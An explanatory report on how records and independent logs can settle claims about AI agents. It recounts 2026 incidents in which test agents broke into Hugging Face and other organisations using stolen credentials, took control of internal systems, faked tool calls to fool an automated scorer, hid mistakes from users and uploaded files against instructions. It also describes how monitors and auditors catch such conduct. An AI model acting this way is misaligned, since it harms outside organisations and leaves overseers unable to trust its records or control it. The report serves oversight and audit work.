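The mail gateway has the best evidence of whether the message went out and to whom, which is what matters most to the customer. Logging there also needs the fewest extra resources, since mail servers already keep logs. At half a kilobyte per message, a month of entries would take up about 5 megabytes. It adds little privacy risk, because the gateway handles the messages anyway and can store a hash instead of the text.

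The independence of a mail server's log depends on who runs the server. An operator with its own mail server could edit that log too. A hosted mail service is a separate company, although the operator is its customer. The recipient's mail server is more independent, because whoever runs it has no contract with the operator. None of these servers would log data that the agent sent through a web form, so the operator would have to block other routes out. Dai and colleagues did this in their main test by confining each run to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy.

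An authorization server's records could settle whether the manager had permitted the agent to use the mail tool that day. Many operators run this server themselves, which makes it no more independent than the harness, so an outside identity service would be better. The delay and the loss of privacy depend on how long a permission lasts. If the manager grants access for a month, one entry covers 20,000 tool calls and reveals very little about any of them. If the agent needs a new token for each call, the server's 20,000 entries can be compared with the harness's record, and a call missing from that record would stand out. But the identity service would then know every system the agent used and when, and each call would have to wait for a token.

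The model provider could check far more of the run, including messages that the model proposed but never sent. It could also help Trestman's patient. If the treatment planner used a hosted model, the provider would have received the requests for 100 plans and returned all 100. If the same company hosted the second model, it would also have the instruction to choose a cheap plan. The provider still couldn't see the operator's ordinary code, but the operator would struggle to explain the 99 unused plans. An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has no such provider, so it would need a different second writer.

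Providers don't necessarily keep a complete account. For Cline and opencode, which receive the model's replies as a continuous stream, Dai and colleagues retrieved stored copies of only 192 of 268 calls and 234 of 316 calls, respectively. Every copy they received matched the ledger, but an auditor could not have checked the other 158 calls. The researchers also retrieved the copies for their main test within 24 hours, whereas a customer may complain months later.

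Keeping the full text for that long would create the greatest privacy risk of the three, because the provider would store the customer files that the agent read. The provider could instead store a hash of each request and each reply. At three model calls per summary, or 30,000 a month, the hashes would total about 2 megabytes a month. The operator would keep the text, and an auditor could check it against the hashes. If the operator destroyed the text, the auditor would know how many calls were missing but not what they contained.

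A provider is less suitable when its own conduct is in question. Suppose the operator says that the model ignored an instruction to leave out medical details, and the provider says that the operator never gave the instruction. Both have copies of the exchange, and both have a reason to change them. If the copies match, neither company can plausibly blame an altered record. If they differ, an auditor can't tell from the copies alone which one is false. It would help if, at the time of the call, the operator signed each request, the provider signed each reply, and each kept the other's signed message. Neither could then forge the other's messages or deny sending its own.

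That remedy fails when the provider is also the operator, as when an AI company runs agents built on its own model. The same company then writes the harness, hosts the model and keeps the second copy. Someone else has to keep the second record, such as an outside mail service or the owner of a database that the agent queried. For agents that work only on internal systems, an embedded evaluator could keep it. METR's agreement with Anthropic bars METR from seeing customer data, but METR could still hold a count of entries and the latest hash. To check that the entries were complete when the harness wrote them, METR would also need to run a logging proxy, and the traffic through that proxy could include customer data.

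## When records settle a claim about an agent

An auditor can use a second record to expose a false one, but also has to know what the two records are supposed to prove. Operators tend to make broad claims, such as "a person approves every external email". Nobody could check that claim, even with complete logs, because it leaves open what counts as approval, which emails it covers and over what period. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) describes what an operator must specify before anyone can test such a claim, and what an auditor may conclude from the available records. Its method extends the framework of Nian and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this paper, from single actions to claims about everything an agent did in a given period.

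### Four things to fix before the check

Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable if an auditor can obtain the relevant records and the operator has fixed four elements in advance. In their main example, an operator claims that a person approved every external email its agent sent in March. The elements are:

1. The policy and its version. Policy P-7 requires an authorization grant for each email. A user must have approved the grant before the email left, and the grant must name the recipient and the hash of the attachment.
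2. The scope, which is the agent's external emails in March.
3. The records and their writers. The agent writes its own log, an authorization server logs the grants it issues, and a mail gateway logs deliveries. Other teams run the server and the gateway.
4. The decision rule. The claim is supported if the records establish that every email in scope had a valid grant, contradicted if they establish that at least one did not, and otherwise undecidable.

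Fixing these elements in advance stops the operator from adjusting the claim to fit the evidence. Otherwise, the operator could read the logs in April and decide that a click in the agent's window had always counted as approval. The version of P-7 matters for a similar reason. If the company relaxed P-7 on 15 March, an email sent on 20 March could comply with the new version but violate the old one.

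Current rules don't ask operators to write claims this way. Zhao and colleagues point out that Article 12 of the EU's AI Act does not specify which records, written by whom, would settle a claim. A draft set of documentation templates from NIST has no defined field for an approval step. An open audit standard could fill the gap with Zhao and colleagues' published worksheet, which anyone may reuse and adapt under its licence.

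### What the method takes from accounting

IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the assurance standard Legara points accountants to, requires an accountant to confirm that several preconditions are met before she accepts a job. The criteria must be suitable, which means relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The intended readers of her report must have access to the criteria, and she must expect to obtain the evidence she needs. If a precondition is missing and the client won't fix it, she must turn the job down unless the law requires her to take it.

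In the email example, P-7 supplies the criteria and the three logs are the evidence. The undecidable verdict has a counterpart too, since an accountant who can't obtain enough evidence must qualify her conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw. IAASB adds that she may not switch to a less demanding form of assurance partway through because evidence is missing. A similar rule for agents would stop an operator from narrowing "every external email" to "every email in the agent's log" once the gateway's records turned out to be missing.

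Financial auditors also distinguish between occurrence and completeness. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, quotes the definitions from another auditing standard, ISA 315. Occurrence means that the recorded transactions happened and belong to the company. Completeness means that the company has recorded every transaction it should have.

To test occurrence, an auditor picks an entry in the agent's log and looks for the matching delivery in the gateway's log. To test completeness, she picks a delivery in the gateway's log and looks for the matching entry in the agent's log. The occurrence test cannot reveal an email that the agent's log omits, because it starts from entries in that log.

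### One month of emails, with five states of evidence

Zhao and colleagues apply the March claim to five states of evidence, A to E. In State A, the auditor has only a list of the agent's tools and its approval settings. The settings may require approval for every external email, but they don't record any emails, so the claim is undecidable.

State B concerns an email, tx-19. All three logs record the same recipient and attachment hash, and the server's log contains the user's approval. The email meets P-7, but that doesn't establish compliance for the rest of the month.

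In State C, the agent's interface recorded that a user had confirmed an email, tx-23, and the gateway delivered it. The server's log is complete and contains no grant. The email therefore violates P-7, and this one violation contradicts the March claim. The violation doesn't show that the user never meant to send the email, nor does it show who was at fault.

In state D, evidence is missing. The agent's entry for tx-31 lists no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to an entry on the server. The server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. The user may have approved the email during that hour, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. The verdict for this email is undecidable, and the auditor reports the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

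In State E, the agent's log has valid signatures and an intact hash chain. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway's log shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no matching grant, so the email violates P-7 if the agent sent it. The auditor can't tell whether it did without another record, such as the gateway's note of which program connected, so the verdict for this email is also undecidable until she finds one.

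Without tx-23, the auditor could not tell whether the March claim was true. To support the claim, the auditor would have to match every delivery in the gateway's March log to a grant.

Comparing tx-23 with the fourth email in State E shows that operators have an awkward incentive to log less. Both left through the gateway without a grant. The auditor could attribute tx-23 to the agent because the agent's log contained it. If the agent had failed to log it, the verdict would probably have been undecidable, which is better for the operator than a contradiction. Zhao and colleagues leave open who should bear the uncertainty when the records don't settle a claim. A buyer could address this in the contract by treating an undecidable claim as a breach whenever the operator failed to keep a record it had promised.

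### Why a click is not a grant

The verdict on tx-23 is justified even though the log has an entry for a click confirming the email, because the agent's own software wrote that entry. A fault that made the agent send an unapproved email could also have made it record a false confirmation. Even if somebody did click, the interface could have shown the user one address while the agent sent the email to another.

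The distinction has a basis in a draft IETF standard, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (*AI-Auth*; Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026). It forbids an agent from treating a confirmation in its own interface as sufficient authorization, and requires the confirmation to be linked to a grant from the authorization server. For example, the server could notify the manager's phone, and she could approve or refuse the email in an authenticator app without giving the agent her credentials. By September 2026 an IETF working group had adopted the draft and replaced it with AIMS, which keeps this rule.

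The draft would not by itself make the March claim auditable. It acknowledges that the phone method doesn't fit well when an agent needs a person's confirmation mid-task, which is when the email agent needs it. Its minimum audit fields include the agent, the person it acts for, the tool, the requested action and the decision, but not the action's arguments. An operator could log that the server allowed the agent to send an email but leave out the recipient and the attachment. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose binding each approval to the exact arguments it covers and adding those arguments to the required fields. The draft also leaves policies and compliance criteria to each organisation, so somebody would still have to write P-7.

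### Two histories with the same records

The verdicts in the example rest on a short proof. Zhao and colleagues assume that the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may omit actions from its records but never records an action it did not take. They also assume that independent writers accurately record what passes through them, and that the audited party can't alter those records. A "world" is one possible history of the month, including the records it left.

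A decision rule f takes as input R(w), some of the records in a world w. If worlds w₁ and w₂ leave the same records, then R(w₁) = R(w₂), so f must return the same verdict in both. If the claim is true in w₁ and false in w₂, "supported" would be wrong in w₂ and "contradicted" would be wrong in w₁. A sound rule, which never returns either wrong verdict, can therefore only return "undecidable".

For instance, an agent might send two emails, each with a valid grant, or it might also send a third without a grant and leave it out of its log. The log is the same in both cases, so an auditor who had only the log could not tell them apart. If an independent gateway recorded the third email as the agent's, its records would differ between the two cases. Together with a complete log of grants, the gateway's record of the third email would contradict the claim that every email the agent sent had a valid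 grant.

Zhao and colleagues use this argument to derive three conditions that an auditor's evidence must meet to support a claim like the one about March.

Coverage requires evidence that would reveal any unapproved email. The agent could have left such an email out of its own log, so the evidence has to come from another record, such as the log of a gateway that every external email has to pass through.

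Approval must be bound to the action's arguments, which for an email include the recipient and the attachment. If the approval named only the recipient, the manager might have approved a price list and the agent might have attached a customer's file instead. The server's log would be the same in either case, so the records could not settle the claim.

One grant can cover several emails if it lists them. The manager could approve a batch of 40 emails, and an auditor could check each recipient and attachment against the grant. Zhao and colleagues warn that asking people to approve every action separately may encourage them to defer to the machine. Neither kind of approval shows what the manager understood. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to understand a system's limitations and stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, and a log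 of approvals doesn't show that the manager can do either.

An intact log can still be incomplete. If an agent sends an email without logging it, the signatures and hashes on its other entries don't change, and neither does a witness's copy of them. The log therefore verifies whether or not the agent sent the email, just as the falsified records verified in the experiments by Dai and colleagues.

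All three conditions are demanding, and meeting them does not guarantee support. But an operator can use them to decide where to spend money. Better signatures on the agent's log would not help support the March claim, but sending all external mail through a gateway that another party runs could.

### How one email can outweigh thousands

A single email that breaks the rule makes a claim about "every" email false, so the auditor needs far less evidence to contradict the claim than to support it. She needs a record of one email that the agent sent and a complete log of grants with none that covers it. Given those records, the email must have gone out without a grant, whatever else happened in March.

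By contrast, 10,000 approved emails in the agent's log can't support the claim, because the agent may have sent another without logging it. Even with a complete gateway log, the auditor has to match all 10,000 deliveries to grants. If she matches 9,999 and can't tell whether the last one had a grant, the claim is undecidable.

Accountants are less strict. They give an opinion that information is correct "in all material respects", which allows for errors too small to affect the decisions of people who rely on it. The IAASB notes that evidence is ordinarily persuasive rather than conclusive. An accountant might therefore give a favourable opinion on a month in which one email out of 10,000 was unapproved, if that email was harmless. Zhao and colleagues do not include materiality in their method.

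An operator could build a tolerance into the claim, for example by claiming that a person approved at least 99.9 per cent of the agent's external emails. Suppose the auditor finds that 9,995 of 10,000 deliveries had valid grants, one did not, and four are undecidable. Even if all four lacked grants, the approval rate would be 99.95 per cent, so the records support the claim. The claim that a person approved every email would fail on the same evidence. The weaker claim may be good enough for a buyer, but it does little for the customer whose file was attached to the unapproved email.

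### "Every action is logged" and "our agent is safe"

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to six common claims, including "every external action is logged." This claim is about the agent's own log, so that log can't serve as evidence that it is complete. For each kind of action in scope, the auditor needs a record made by a system other than the agent. This could be the mail gateway's log for emails, a database's own log for queries, and a network proxy's log for web requests. If the agent can also make payments and no other system records them, the claim is undecidable even if every email and query matches.

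A narrower claim, such as "the agent's log contains every email it sent through the gateway in March", would need only one writer besides the agent. The fourth email in State E would contradict this claim if the gateway's records showed that the agent had sent it. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor that advertises "tamper-proof logs" which record the agent does not write.

Records cannot settle the claim "Our agent is safe" because an auditor cannot measure "safe" on its own. The IAASB does not accept vague descriptions of expectations as suitable criteria. The operator would have to name a harm, a version of the agent, a test and a threshold. For example, it might claim that version 4 of its email agent disclosed customer data in no more than 1 in 1,000 runs of a named test. An auditor could check that claim, but it would cover only the agent's behavior in that test.

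An average score can also hide large differences between data sources. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with CatchBench, their benchmark for methods that detect agents with more permissions than their tasks require. One method, which combines five rules, has an overall F1 score of 0.654 on 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and both missed cases and false alarms lower it. A trivial rule that flags every configuration scores 0.601. The method's score ranges from 0.411 on one source to 0.961 on another, and it does slightly worse than the trivial rule on two of the six.

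Even the 0.961 is less impressive than it looks, because a rule that uses only the order in which a configuration declares its contents scores a perfect 1.000 on the same source. A high score there therefore reflects how someone assembled the data. If a vendor quoted 0.654 as proof that its agent was safe, the number would be correct but would not support the claim. Zhao and colleagues advise buyers to ask for the results on each source, the score of a trivial rule, and the version tested.

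### Accurate witnesses and other assumptions

Zhao and colleagues invented the March emails and have not tested the method. They propose an experiment in which researchers would plant known violations in a complete set of records, then delete fields, entries or the whole independent log, and sign the shortened agent log again. The researchers would measure how often auditors reached the right verdict or wrongly reported a contradiction, and how long each check took. The proofs show what auditors can't conclude from certain records, but finding out how well auditors would apply the method requires such a test.

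These findings depend heavily on the assumption that independent writers are accurate. In State C, the auditor reports a violation because the server's log contains no grant, so if the log had lost the grant, she would wrongly accuse the operator. If a server fails to log one grant in 10,000, a month with 10,000 properly approved emails has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.9999^10,000) of containing at least one that looks unapproved. Before reporting a contradiction based on one email, an auditor should look for evidence that the grant log has no gaps. Numbering the grants consecutively would help, because a missing number would show that the server had lost an entry.

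People can falsify records too. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) relies on the result of Zhao and colleagues and separates a record's form, which software can check, from its truth, which no check on the record alone can establish. A false record passed all of Brandes's proposed checks. Brandes also cites Chappidi and colleagues' survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described coworkers falsifying records or adjusting their timing and content. The survey covered record-keeping in organisations generally, not automatic gateway logs, so it is better evidence about records that people write themselves.

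The model also treats a gateway as independent if another team in the same company runs it. That may be enough for a manager who suspects the agent's developers, but not for a customer in a dispute with the company.

The method cannot check some rules at all. P-7 covers the recipient and the attachment but not the text of the message, so the agent could add a customer's medical details to an approved email without violating it. The operator could add a hash of the text to the grant to show that the manager approved those exact words. But if a rule said that emails may include only what the recipient needs, someone would still have to read the email and judge whether it complied. Zhao and colleagues also leave out privacy and chains of agents that delegate work to one another, and caution that a verdict on a policy does not decide whether the operator broke the law.

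The operator also chooses which claims to make. The company behind Trestman's treatment planner could claim that a doctor approves every treatment plan, bind each approval to the full text of the plan, and have an outside service log the approvals and the plans that reach patients. The records might support the claim for every patient, even if the company's code had discarded 99 other plans and shown the doctor only the cheapest.

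## What investigators could reconstruct after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, investigators had to use records to reconstruct how AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measured the agents' skill at exploiting software flaws. Some of its tasks had no valid solution, and the agents looked for other ways to pass. Each company held part of the evidence, and for four days after Hugging Face announced the breach, neither knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

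### What Hugging Face could see

In its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, Hugging Face attributed an intrusion to an autonomous agent system but could not identify the model behind it. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and hired outside forensic specialists. It first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the log was full of attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers, and says it finished in hours what would usually take days.

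A fuller account followed on 27 July. According to passages that skybrian reproduces in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Its main source was a computer outside both companies that the agents had taken over and used as a base. While shutting the agents out, Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from that computer and matched them with its own. The total therefore includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, and the agents may have taken many more.

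At one action a minute, a person would need 293 hours, or about 37 eight-hour working days, to read all the actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 actions on 11 July alone. At the same rate, sixteen people would need about eight hours each to read that day's actions. A minute per action may be too little, since the events were mixed with agents' monologues and with test code that looked like malicious software, according to SANS's *SEC536*, a course page from a cybersecurity training company.

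Even with this much evidence, Hugging Face had to correct its account. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the recovered activity lasted about four and a half days, but the agents spent only about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems. Investigators use these dates to decide which logs to preserve and which safeguards to examine, so an error could cause them to lose evidence.

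### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI had the alerts from its own monitoring and the transcripts of the agents' runs, which included the models' written reasoning. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI dates the first alert in this series to 27 June, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an internal service as an improvised message board. On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

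On 5 July, after the service failed, responders found an unauthorised administrator account on it. OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats the earlier alerts as missed warnings. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, and that the leaders of incident response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered.

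The day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Another internal alert followed on 19 July. The next day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, and that its evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

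OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection by comparing records, which they began doing only after OpenAI had found the stolen credentials and contacted Hugging Face. The credentials happened to link the two companies' records, which is what Kühlewind and Birkholz want a shared identifier to do.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings. It also let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research investigate, and they published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The researchers took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

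OpenAI set the period the researchers could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how it had investigated or whether its planned remedies were adequate. The researchers therefore had no mandate to judge how OpenAI had handled the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. They also could not search the company's systems themselves and had to request data from OpenAI, which decided what to supply.

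The first visits showed that a selection of records can mislead investigators. OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out what was missing, the researchers drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and tried to trace each to the run that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could trace only three of those to a run. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then searched for any run that had accessed the board and provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had.

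Using the combined set of about 1,300 transcripts, the researchers traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them, and another six to a likely author. Accountants use the same kind of test to check whether records are complete. With a sample of 100, the true share of messages traceable to an exact action could plausibly be anywhere from 86 to 97 per cent. If it was 93 per cent, the transcripts lacked the actions behind about 4,400 of the board's roughly 63,000 ordinary messages.

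From these records, Wijk and colleagues established that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' written reasoning also gave evidence of motive, which Hugging Face's server logs could not. The researchers concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test would be scored, whereas OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the tasks. Either kind of information could help an agent pass, but the two explanations suggest different fixes to the test.

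Nobody could have read all the transcripts, many of which ran to several million tokens. If the average was only one million, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 65,000 hours, or about 36 years of full-time work. The researchers gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents overlooked a large amount of data in one early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers caught those errors but expect that others remain.

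### Gaps and false entries

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated those from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 actions so the researchers could check this method, but said it could not reconstruct the rest with the time and computing power available. Some activity was also missing because the agents' working environments had reset and erased recent entries. The researchers estimated that this loss was 3 to 4 per cent of what the agents did after they found the message board.

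By 19 July, agents had gained administrator control of the system that held the message board, so they could have changed old messages before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues found no successful edits in the transcripts they had and think tampering is unlikely, but they cannot rule it out.

The researchers found that at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contained a tool call that an agent had faked, so the entry did not match what had run. All the cases they found were small, obvious experiments. The agents' reasoning suggests that the fakes were meant to deceive the automated scorer, not people. The researchers' first search for deception had missed even these obvious cases, and a more careful forgery would have been harder to spot.

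OpenAI, however, reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That appears to conflict with the researchers' finding, since they read transcripts that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI may mean a different set of logs, or it may have missed these cases. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. An outsider would need both sets of logs to settle this.

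OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the researchers' report. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning, down from over a hundred in the private version, and removed some details of method. The researchers state that, except where noted, the redactions hid nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that their concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in influenced their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their findings.

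According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had earlier said that a thorough investigation could take weeks or months and would include checking whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. The six days at OpenAI were closer to what METR calls a narrower initial investigation.

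### How long outsiders waited

Hugging Face had its own security staff and logs, so it could announce the breach without waiting for OpenAI. In several other cases, the public or the affected organisation waited much longer to find out. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that Anthropic had disclosed breaches dating back to April, which occurred during tests that were also supposed to avoid real targets.

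In June, an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI didn't notice until August, and didn't tell the government until September.

| Incident | When it happened | When outsiders learned of it | Shortest possible delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI model uploads a file so that it can cite it | October 2025 | 16 September 2026, from OpenAI | Ten and a half months |
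| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April 2026 | 30 July, from Anthropic | Three months for the earliest breach |
| OpenAI's agents take over a dormant German wiki | Spring 2026 | Early September, from Reuters | Over two months |
| An OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | June 2026 | September, when OpenAI told the government | Two months |
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July 2026 | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI | Five days; ten days |

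The delay was shortest in the case where the victim itself detected the intrusion and published first. But five cases can't establish a general rule, particularly because the table omits undisclosed incidents.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI officials knew about the German wiki and chose not to disclose it, according to Reuters reporting that NDTV summarises in *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. The company said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It then promised criteria for reporting unauthorised activity that falls short of a security breach.

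OpenAI published the promised framework on 16 September. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* quotes a post in which the company called the framework a first step towards standards for which cases developers should disclose and what their reports should contain. An employee who notices a possible incident reports it to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate. If they do, safety and alignment teams examine the case, and the company then decides whether to publish it. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), complex cases, especially those involving other companies, go to a "Large Investigation" track, where OpenAI would have placed the Hugging Face breach.

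OpenAI published six reports with the framework. In one case from April, a group of agents had instructions to complete a workbook using only local files. They had trouble sharing files, so one uploaded the files to the public internet and sent the others a link. Other reports describe models that hid mistakes from users or wrote unauthorised instructions into summaries of their work. OpenAI cautions that the six reports do not cover all known cases or show how often such behaviour occurs.

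That caution limits what an outsider can learn from the reports. Suppose a company publishes six incidents one year and twelve the next. Its agents may have behaved worse, its staff may have looked harder, or it may have become more willing to publish. To tell these explanations apart, a reader would need the number of cases that staff flagged, the number investigated and the reasons for withholding the rest. For now OpenAI makes those decisions itself, although it says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. It is also working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

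### What different rules might have changed

Nobody can rerun the summer of 2026 under other rules, so the judgments here are inferences from the published accounts.

An open record format would have helped most with the missing times, since it could require a time in every entry, as Sharif's draft format does. It could also require a marker whenever an agent's environment resets, so readers would at least know where the gaps were. An open format probably would not have brought the two companies together any sooner, because neither had a reason to show its logs to the other. Agent identifiers would not have helped much either, because the agents were using other people's credentials.

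A log kept by a second writer could have exposed the faked tool calls. If someone outside OpenAI had stored a hash of the message board on 13 July, investigators could also have checked whether the messages up to that date had changed by 20 July. But the second writer would have to be beyond the agents' reach. These agents took control of systems inside OpenAI, so a log on the same network might have been no safer than the transcripts. Hugging Face's server logs were more useful because they let outsiders check part of OpenAI's account against evidence that OpenAI did not write. A customer whose details an agent has emailed to a stranger usually has no such independent evidence.

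Better records would not have fixed the response to the early alerts, because OpenAI's staff already had enough evidence on 27 June and 5 July to see that agents were misusing an internal service. The company let the tests continue or soon restarted them. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If staff follow it, that rule addresses the problem more directly than a new log format would. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the alert would have prevented the breach only if someone had then stopped the run.

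A legal duty to disclose would have made the most difference to the German wiki and the second Medicare delay, because in both cases OpenAI knew something outsiders did not. It could not have shortened the first Medicare delay, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the incident. For Hugging Face, the effect would depend on what triggers the duty. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it found the connection and the public a day later, so a deadline starting from that discovery would have changed little. If the duty had also covered the compromise of OpenAI's own service on 5 July, an outside authority might have asked questions before the tests resumed.

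OpenAI stayed silent about the wiki on the grounds that it did not count as a security incident, and a duty to report only security incidents could let companies do the same. A duty to report whenever an agent gains access that nobody gave it would cover the wiki, the Medicare portal and the events of 5 July. It would also produce many trivial reports, so a regulator might accept a brief notice for most cases and require a full account only when the agent had reached another organisation's systems.

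Disclosure would still leave the company in control of the evidence. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asks why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Prosecutors could demand records that OpenAI would not volunteer, but they would be looking for proof of a crime, and employees might say less to them than to a researcher. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* proposes the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, as a closer model. The reader wants a neutral body with that level of access and control over its own report, and would consider legally requiring companies to submit to it after a sufficiently severe incident. Investigators with such powers could set their own dates and questions, and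 would not have to worry that the company might not invite them back after a critical report.

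## Whether AI systems can do the auditing

An investigator who can demand every record still has to read them all. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, the recovered actions alone numbered about 17,600. Whether an audit needs AI depends on the task. Trestman proposes watchbots on the assumption that only AI auditors can keep up with AI agents, but ordinary software can check records against a fixed rule. Where no rule settles whether an agent behaved acceptably, for now a person or a language model has to judge. An auditor can also test a live agent with invented situations to see how it responds.

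### What ordinary software can check

A short program can check that a person approved every external email by matching the mail gateway's log with the log of grants. It can check 10,000 emails in seconds and gives the same answer every time, and anyone with the logs can rerun it. On similar work, the mechanical comparison that Dai and colleagues built was more accurate in its main test than any of their AI readers had been.

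*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), a study of automatic detectors on arithmetic and chemistry tasks, found that a detector's output could follow its rule exactly and still describe the run poorly. For example, a program that checks only whether approval was granted would pass a manager who approved 400 emails in one minute. Someone would have to write another rule or read the run to catch that.

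### How well models judge an agent's conduct

Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, measured how well a model can identify harmful runs by reading records of an agent's actions. The runs came from OpenAgentSafety, a public set of simulated office tasks in which some of the agent's colleagues press it to do something unsafe. Claude Sonnet 5.5 examined every action along with the steps before it, and flagged 81.5 per cent of the harmful runs and 11.8 per cent of the safe ones.

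They then used a set of rules to filter the actions, so that the model read only those the rules flagged as risky. Detection fell to 72.8 per cent and false alarms to 5.9 per cent, and the system used 69 per cent fewer tokens. The lower false-alarm figure is uncertain because it represents only four of 68 safe runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 14 per cent. On a separate set of runs, the same system wrongly flagged 24.2 per cent.

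Reading each run in full caught ten harmful runs that the cheaper system missed. In five, its rules never passed the decisive action to its model. Two of those actions were clicks that the record identified only by number, so a better record might have helped. In the other five, the model read the decisive action but judged it too leniently. The test was easier than real auditing because Zhang and colleagues kept only runs on which two earlier checks agreed about whether the agent had done harm.

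*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) compared AI readers with people on a related job, finding faults in the tests that developers give to agents. The AI readers found several faults that people reading a random sample would probably have missed, including tasks that accidentally supplied the answer. But performance varied widely. GPT-5.4 caught 93 per cent of the runs that showed a task could be solved by guessing, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 17 per cent of the runs with broken tools.

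Missing context caused some of the errors. One test left out software packages on purpose, and the scanners reported their absence as a fault. An auditor that hasn't been given an operator's policies would make similar mistakes with the email agent. Mohl and colleagues conclude that people should verify the flags. Their graders could see the scanners' output on the final test, which may have made them agree with the scanners more often.

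Transluce, one of the four organisations now assessing OpenAI, makes Docent, a tool for this kind of reading. Docent searches and summarises agents' transcripts, and helps users turn a vague idea such as "cheating" into a procedure that a model can apply. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) checked samples of Docent's flags on three benchmarks and found that 87, 94 and 100 per cent were correct. It did not measure how many cases Docent missed, because finding misses in long transcripts is much harder than checking flags.

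A high share of correct flags can also reflect how common a fault is. Suppose a reader catches 80 per cent of bad runs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of good ones. If half of all runs are bad, 94 per cent of its flags are correct, but that share falls below 2 per cent if only one run in 1,000 is bad.

### AgentAudit

*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source auditor developed through an internship programme at India's electronics and IT ministry. The auditor uses only the record of a finished run. Ten modules each give a score from 0 to 100 for things such as the agent's plan, its choice of tools and its resistance to attack. The auditor combines these scores into a weighted average, identifies the stage at which the run went wrong, and distinguishes agents that refused a malicious instruction from those that failed to understand it.

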